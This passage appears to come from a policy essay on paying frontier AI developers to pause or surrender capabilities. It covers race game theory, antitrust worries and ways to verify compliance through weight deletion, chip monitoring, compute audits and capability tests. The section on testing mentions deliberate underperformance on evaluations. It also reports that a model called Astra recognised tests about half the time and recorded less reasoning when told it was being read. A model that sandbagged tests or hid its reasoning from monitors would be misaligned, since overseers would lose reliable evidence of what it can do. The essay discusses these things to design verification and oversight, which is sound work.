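How much AI work would leak to developers outside the deal depends mainly on how far they are behind the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models are about four months behind, and Bellamy estimates that his own institute's model is about six months behind. If these developers kept up their current pace, they would therefore be ahead of the leaders for at least half of a 12-month pause.

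Developers outside the pause might not keep up their pace. Followers learn from the leaders' products and can train on their models' answers, so progress would probably get harder without leaders to copy. But customers who wanted something better than a paused model would buy from the outsiders, and that revenue would help the outsiders advance. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. Leakage into open models is also harder to reverse than leakage into Oregon's salmon fishery, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

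These losses compound. Suppose a government pays $10 billion to idle a million chips, or $10,000 a chip. If 40% of the chips would have been idle anyway, the payment idles only 600,000 more. If a quarter of the work those 600,000 would have done moves abroad, the net reduction is 450,000 chips, at about $22,000 each.

### Can payment slow a race?

All of this matters more if the developers think they are in a race. In Tan (2025), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human cognitive work. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are

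leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

where V is the value of the prize, S is the follower's share of it, π is the chance that the system is safe, D is what a catastrophe would cost each player, and I is the cost of deploying. The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following.

Suppose the prize is worth $60 billion and the follower gets none of it. The system has a 50% chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each player $100 billion, and deploying costs $10 billion. The leader's expected payoff is 30 − 50 − 10 = −$30 billion, and the follower's is −$50 billion. Each would rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from $20 billion to $120 billion. A worse catastrophe would extend the region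 without deterring either player. If the catastrophe cost twice as much, the region would run to $220 billion.

A payer would have to cover the $20 billion gap between the two payoffs to make a player content to follow, however bad the catastrophe would be. But if each player were sure the other would wait, neither would need payment, because deploying would turn a payoff of zero into a $30 billion loss. A trustworthy agreement could then do more than a payment. Tan cites a 2025 paper in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon find that cooperation is stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan objects that their model describes players who haven't started racing, whereas in his the other side is already going ahead. The disagreement is mostly about whether developers in 2026 can still make a believable promise to wait, which depends on whether anyone can detect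 hidden work.

Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make the leader liable for the harm it causes, which is difficult to enforce after a catastrophe that kills everyone. The other is to have the winner share the prize. In the example, the suicide region closes only if the follower gets about 45% of the prize. With a 30% share, the region moves up to prizes between $50 billion and $171 billion, so sharing prevents the race for small prizes but not for larger ones.

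*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is more useful for studying what happens when payment attracts new competitors. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model. Each company has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a company down, so its score is c − s. The company with the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves everyone with zero.

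Suppose winning safely is worth 1 and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − e, where e is how much worse it is to lose. Suppose also that the companies can see each other's capabilities, the leader chooses safety level s, and the runner-up is behind by a gap g. The runner-up can still win by choosing a safety level just below s − g. Its expected payoff is then about s − g instead of (1 − e)s, so it gains whenever s is greater than g/e. The leader therefore has to keep its safety at or below g/e to stay ahead.

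Paying the losers makes e smaller and lets the leader be more careful. But each new company tends to reduce the gap between the top two. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average gap is 1/(n + 1) for n companies, which gives these levels of safety:

| Companies | Average gap | Safety if losers get nothing | Safety if losers get half as much as the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 33% | 67% |
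| 5 | 0.17 | 17% | 33% |

With two companies in the race, paying the loser doubles the chance of avoiding disaster from 33%. If the payment attracts three more companies, the chance falls back to 33%. This calculation probably exaggerates the problem, since most real entrants would be too weak to threaten the leader. It still suggests that a government should pay only companies that were already in the race on a past date. The payment should also depend on the race ending safely, because a loser that is paid either way has less reason to care how the winner behaves.

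A more elaborate scheme tries to do without an outside payer. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), developers would voluntarily fund safety research out of their gains from the race. A broker would help them share compute and data, then charge a fee equal to the expected harm from the resulting faster progress. The scheme therefore has to speed up AI to pay for making it safer. Another version, *Self-Funded Pigovian Matchmaker as a Mechanism for De-Escalating the AGI Race*, concedes that each deal makes the race more dangerous if enough of the funded research also improves capabilities.

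### Would a freeze make the leaders richer?

Paying only existing companies strengthens a complaint that many smaller firms made in September 2026, when the heads of the largest developers called for a slowdown. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said in an NPR article republished by WKAR that "a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown is not a neutral safety policy". He argued that it would lock in the advantage of the few companies that already have the most compute and money. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, said that rivals shut out in this way can only sell themselves to a leading company or go out of business. Subscribers made a related complaint in their antitrust suit.

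The leaders could also gain in less obvious ways. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* suggests that a voluntary slowdown could head off stricter laws, and that costly safety standards could keep smaller competitors from catching up. A slowdown would also give developers time to recoup their spending, and a respectable excuse if their models stopped improving for other reasons. None of this proves the companies are insincere, since a policy can be both safer for the public and profitable for them.

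The case for shared limits starts from a different unfairness, which is that the companies that take the risks most seriously lose customers if they slow down alone. Amodei wants rules that cover the whole industry, and eventually other countries, for roughly this reason. EconoTimes, despite its suspicions, also accepts that companies will hesitate to limit their models if they fear falling behind competitors. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, wants the United States and China to negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models. Amodei would accept a global agreement only if it was fully verifiable or limited enough that cheating wouldn't be a mortal military threat.

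Both sides have a point, and much depends on the kind of limit. If everyone must stop where they are, Bellamy's institute stays six months behind for as long as the freeze lasts, which benefits OpenAI and Anthropic. If everyone must stop at the same capability level, the institute can keep working until it reaches that level, and the leaders lose their advantage in about six months. A common ceiling is therefore much fairer to smaller firms, but it leaves more companies with models close to the danger level.

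The fishing buybacks offer a fair way to fund such payments. In the Bering Sea, the fishermen who stayed in business had to repay $75 million of the $90.2 million cost. *Can vessel buybacks pay off* (2017) reports that five years later, the US government retired 91 boats from the Pacific groundfish fleet with $10 million of public money and a $36 million loan, which the remaining fleet would repay over 30 years. In the earlier example of a 12-month pause, a developer came out $5 billion ahead when every competitor paused and demand for old models was strong. A government that believed those figures would have no reason to pay the leaders, and could reasonably charge them part of the cost of compensating smaller companies that had to stop before they had a product to sell.

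## Checking that a capability has been given up

A payer also has to check that the developer gave up the capability it was paid to give up. Inspectors can't observe a capability directly, but they can test a model or examine the things that produce the capability. Compute is fairly easy to monitor, weights are harder, and what the staff know is almost impossible to observe.

### What inspectors could see

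Model weights are files, so an inspector can watch a technician delete them. The inspector first has to check that they are the right files, for instance by running the model on a few thousand questions and comparing its answers with those that paying customers get. The inspector then records each file's hash, a short string of characters computed from its contents, and looks for the same hashes on the developer's other machines. Cloud companies that serve the model can search their own machines. Finally, the technician overwrites or shreds the drives.

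This deals with every copy that the inspector knows about. But a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The developer's records may list every copy it made in the normal way and still miss one made by an employee or a thief. Searching for the model's hash won't catch a dishonest seller either, because changing a single weight changes the hash completely and leaves the model working as before. Inspectors who find a hidden copy can prove that somebody cheated, but they can't rule out other copies, however many drives they search.

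Developers also save earlier versions of a model during training and may train smaller models on its answers. A contract that covers only the weights on sale would leave these earlier versions and smaller models in place.

Auditors with access to the company's systems can read its training code and rerun part of a job to check that the code does what the developer claims. Deleting the code achieves less, because the people who wrote it can rewrite it, probably faster than the first time. A developer that hands over every document about a training method can still use the method if its staff remember it. Confidentiality agreements between companies usually require the recipient to return or destroy documents, but some include a "residuals" clause that lets the recipient's staff keep using what they remember.

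Outsiders can at least find out where the staff work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website If Anyone Builds It. The draft quotes David Luan, who ran an Amazon research lab, as saying that there are fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant budget to build a frontier model. It suggests that inspectors interview such researchers and monitor their jobs and whereabouts. This would be quite intrusive, and the interviews would reveal only what the researchers chose to disclose.

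Governments had a similar problem with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s, and paid many of them to do civilian research. The grants gave the funders regular contact with the scientists and some evidence of how they spent their time, but the scientists kept their knowledge of weapons. The money also often went to the wrong people. In 2007 GAO reviewed 97 projects in one American programme and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 participants had not claimed any weapons experience. A payer could identify a frontier developer's key staff more easily, but would find it harder to keep them in the programme. The Soviet scientists had often gone unpaid for months, whereas a leading AI engineer can turn down a grant and take another job.

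Auditors can list a developer's datasets and check its payments to companies that supply data. But much of the raw data comes from the public internet, so anyone can collect it again. Data that a company makes itself is harder to replace, but as easy to copy as the model's weights. The AI Futures Project warns that a company might generate a lot of data before a pause and save it for later training. An inspection that began on the first day of the pause would be too late to prevent this.

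Compute is the best thing to check, because chips are physical and expensive. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that inspectors can measure a chip's speed and memory and see how many chips are connected, and that only a few companies have large numbers of them. It is harder to tell from outside whether a working chip is training a model or running one for customers. Casper (2025) argues that even honest companies would need common rules on what to count. A developer might, for example, leave out the compute used in failed experiments.

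### Orders to delete a model

The United States Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces privacy and consumer law, has ordered several companies to delete models. Under its 2021 settlement, the photo app company Everalbum had 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed with its users' biometric information. It also had to confirm the deletion to the FTC in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order did not require an outside expert to search the company's servers.

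Everalbum probably lost very little. It had closed the app in August 2020 and, by its own account, released a new face recognition model that September without using the app's photos, so it had replaced the old model months before the order became final. This was legal because the FTC objected to how the company had obtained its data, not to face recognition itself.

The agency has since imposed similar terms on other companies. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms it had developed with data collected illegally from children. Edmodo, an education platform, and Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, accepted comparable orders in 2023. Later that year the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete face recognition data and anything developed from it, and to tell other companies holding such material to do the same. It also accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition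 for surveillance in its shops. The ban is probably easier to check than the deletion, since shop staff would notice if the system came back.

A sworn statement is useful because the signer risks prosecution if it is false, and an employee who knows it is false can report it. That may be enough when the deleted model is worth little. But the maximum penalty for breaking the Everalbum order was a little over $40,000 per violation, while a frontier developer might earn billions from a hidden copy. An executive could also swear in good faith that the company had deleted everything and be wrong.

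### Buying uranium by the tonne

The United States had much better evidence when it bought uranium from Russian nuclear weapons. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold the result as fuel for American power stations. An American company paid for the fuel on delivery, and the last shipment arrived in December 2013.

Paying by the shipment worked because the buyer could calculate how much weapons material had gone into the fuel. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope that bombs need, and weapons material contains about 90%. Mixing one tonne at 90% with 28.5 tonnes at 1.5% gives 29.5 tonnes at 4.5%, which suits a power station. At that ratio, 500 tonnes would yield about 14,750 tonnes of fuel. Russia delivered about 14,400 tonnes, and the mix varied somewhat. American monitors regularly visited the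 Russian plants, and instruments on the pipes measured the uranium as it was blended.

Even so, the monitors never watched Russia dismantle the warheads, and Russia kept several hundred more tonnes of highly enriched uranium. The United States could accept this because every tonne that a power station burned could no longer go into a bomb, whatever Russia still had.

Like frontier AI, the uranium was valuable, had both peaceful and military uses, and belonged to very few owners. But a developer that deletes nine of its ten copies of a model is still as capable as before, and an inspector cannot calculate how many copies there should be. Russia had stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons by the end of the 1980s and would have needed large plants to start again, whereas a developer can train a replacement model on the chips it uses for ordinary business. The uranium scheme also largely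 paid for itself because the buyer could sell the fuel, while a payer that retires a dangerous capability has nothing to sell.

### Gathering the chips

Chips are more like uranium, because destroying one leaves one fewer. MIRI's draft treaty therefore concentrates on chips. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require developers to get an international agency's approval for runs above 10²². Countries would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and bring it into a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

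The owners would keep their chips. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that large data centres could stay where they are under private ownership, while smaller owners might have to move their chips into a shared building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. A payer could therefore pay owners to restrict how they use their chips, which might cost much less than buying them.

A buyback could also copy some of the draft's procedures. Inspectors would count a broken chip as working until they had certified its destruction, so nobody could declare a working chip broken and keep it. Countries would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and let inspectors watch the move.

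Inside the monitored sites, inspectors would use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some declared jobs to check that the results match. If this isn't enough to rule out forbidden training, the owners would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they are off. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks the technical tools aren't ready and that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down. He describes himself as a non-expert, but MIRI broadly agrees about the tools and expects reliable remote monitoring of chips to take two to five years to develop.

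This could make a verified pause extremely expensive. The earlier estimates for a 12-month pause assumed extra sales from idle training chips, but a developer that has to switch everything off loses those and its existing sales too. Better monitoring tools could therefore save a payer a lot of money. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly argues that work on verification now could make later agreements cheaper and reduce their security risks.

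The main gap in MIRI's plan is undeclared chips. If Anyone Builds It describes clusters of 100,000 chips as easy to find, 10,000 as probably fairly easy, 1,000 as uncertain, and fewer than 100 as potentially quite difficult. By its estimate, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. At the same speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 would reach the limit in 12 days. A payer worried only about much larger models has more room for error, because the same cluster would need over three years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

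That margin would shrink as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 3,300 next year and 1,100 the year after. In roughly two years, the cluster needed could shrink from one that inspectors would probably find to one they might miss. One big advance could shorten that time. Researchers attribute a 7.2-fold reduction in the operations needed to the transformer, the design behind most current models.

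For this reason MIRI would also restrict research into better methods, which it admits is controversial. Checking compliance with this restriction would depend heavily on interviews and whistleblowers. The draft would require governments to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. It would also let inspectors demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country.

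### Auditing how a company uses its compute

The AI Futures Project proposes a less drastic check that would leave the data centres running. Under its Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD), a company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and what data it used. The company would then sort the jobs into categories such as capability research and serving customers, and publish the share of compute used for each, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the figures. Any cap on capability research would need a similar check.

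*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditor's work into checking that the compute it can see is going where the company claims and that the company isn't using any other compute. For the first check, Larsen and Dean suggest publishing descriptions of about 30 projects that the company does not count as capability research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of that compute actually went to capability research, the chance of picking at least one mislabelled project would be about 96%. If only 1% did, the chance would be about 26%, though it would rise with each new report. But the auditor also has to recognise a mislabelled project, and Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define capability research precisely.

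Hidden compute is a bigger worry, because a developer could get another company to do some of its research on chips the auditor never sees. Larsen and Dean also mention dishonest executives, and conspiracies among staff that the executives don't know about. Some customers' conversations would also be missing from the logs, because the company has promised not to keep them.

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic method would withstand a company with strong reasons to cheat, but they argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. They are not very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

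Suppose an error of 6% means that a developer could hide 6% of its total compute, and that the developer normally spends 64% on capability research. In Gan's model, progress depends on the square root of research compute, so the developer could still advance at √(6/64), or about 31%, of its normal pace during a supposedly complete pause. A 12-month pause would then delay its next models by only about eight months. The error matters less under a partial limit. With a 15% cap, the developer's true share could be 21%, which would make progress about 18% faster than agreed.

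The essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals such as the split between training and inference aren't enough to rule out secret development. It recommends capturing evidence of individual jobs in a form that a company can't later swap for a more innocent record. This would make cheating harder, but auditors would see much more of the company's confidential work.

### Testing whether a model stays below a ceiling

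A payer could test what a developer's models can do instead of monitoring the developer's activities. The contract might forbid any model that completes more than a fifth of a set of private tasks. Testers would need access to all the developer's models, including unreleased ones, with the safety blocks switched off. They would give each model good tools and several attempts, and test it again after further training.

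A test can show that a model has an ability, but can't completely rule it out. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be almost 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, anyone who ran the model another 100 times would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

A low score may also mean that the model is underperforming. A developer that is paid to stay below the ceiling has a reason to make its model do badly, and a model might do badly without being told to if it can tell that it is being tested. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that testers found OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that it was being read. Neither finding shows that Astra concealed an ability, but both make a low score less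 reassuring.

The AI Futures Project thinks testers could probably detect deliberate underperformance. They could train the model a little more on the tested tasks and see whether its score jumps, which would suggest it already had most of the ability. They could also use AI systems to search the developer's research records for signs that the developer had trained the model to fail.

Both methods require access to the weights and records, because a developer's public statements are a poor substitute. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, examined 61 public claims by 12 model creators and found that outsiders could directly verify only 21% of them. The sample was small and he designed the scoring method himself, but a payer would still be unwise to release money based on such claims.

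A developer also has an incentive to make its models look dangerous before it signs the contract and weak afterwards. The payer should therefore have the same testers use equally difficult tasks before and after signing, and be suspicious of a sudden drop in ability that the developer can't explain.

### Paying for months instead of promises

Paying for inactivity month by month is safer for the payer than paying once for a permanent surrender. Inspectors can confirm each month that a group of chips was switched off or serving only customers. If they catch the developer cheating, the payer loses a month or two of payments. A permanent surrender works only if the developer keeps no hidden copies, which nobody can confirm on the day of payment or afterwards.

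Suppose a developer deletes a model's weights but keeps its team. The deleted model earned $2 billion a month, and the team can train an equally capable one in eight months for $1 billion. If a government pays $24 billion for the deletion and doesn't monitor the developer afterward, the developer can start retraining the next day. It would lose $16 billion of earnings and spend $1 billion on training, so it would come out $7 billion ahead. The government would have paid $3 billion for each month without the model.

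Suppose the government instead pays $2.2 billion a month for as long as auditors confirm that the developer isn't training a replacement. If the developer starts retraining at the beginning of the third month and the auditors notice by the end of it, the government stops paying after $4.4 billion and has seven months to react before the new model is ready. Over the eight months of retraining, the developer gives up $17.6 billion in payments and spends another $1 billion to get back a model that earns less than the government was paying.

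The deal could still fail if the developer expected to build a much better model. If the new model would earn $5 billion a month, the developer would make up its losses in less than seven months of sales. The monthly payment may need to rise as methods improve, or the government may need the power to forbid retraining.

The payer should still insist on deletion, because it provides those months of warning. A developer that had only switched its model off could switch it back on in an afternoon. Keeping the team together may also be less of a problem than it looks, because auditors can interview staff who work in one known building but might lose track of people who left to start new companies.

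A developer with enough undeclared chips could still secretly train a replacement while collecting the monthly payments. Selling the new model openly would reveal the breach, so the developer would have trouble making money from it, but it could use the model for its own research or share it with a government. The payer would need whistleblowers to discover this, and could offer them a reward that is large compared with their salaries but small compared with the monthly payment.

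Another problem is that a government that paid for 12 months of idle training chips might see a large jump in capabilities in the thirteenth. Lifland warns that if a pause stops only training runs, better methods keep accumulating and the developer can use them all at once when training resumes. To avoid this, the contract should also limit the compute used for research experiments and let training resume gradually, although it can't stop the developer's staff from planning what to try first.
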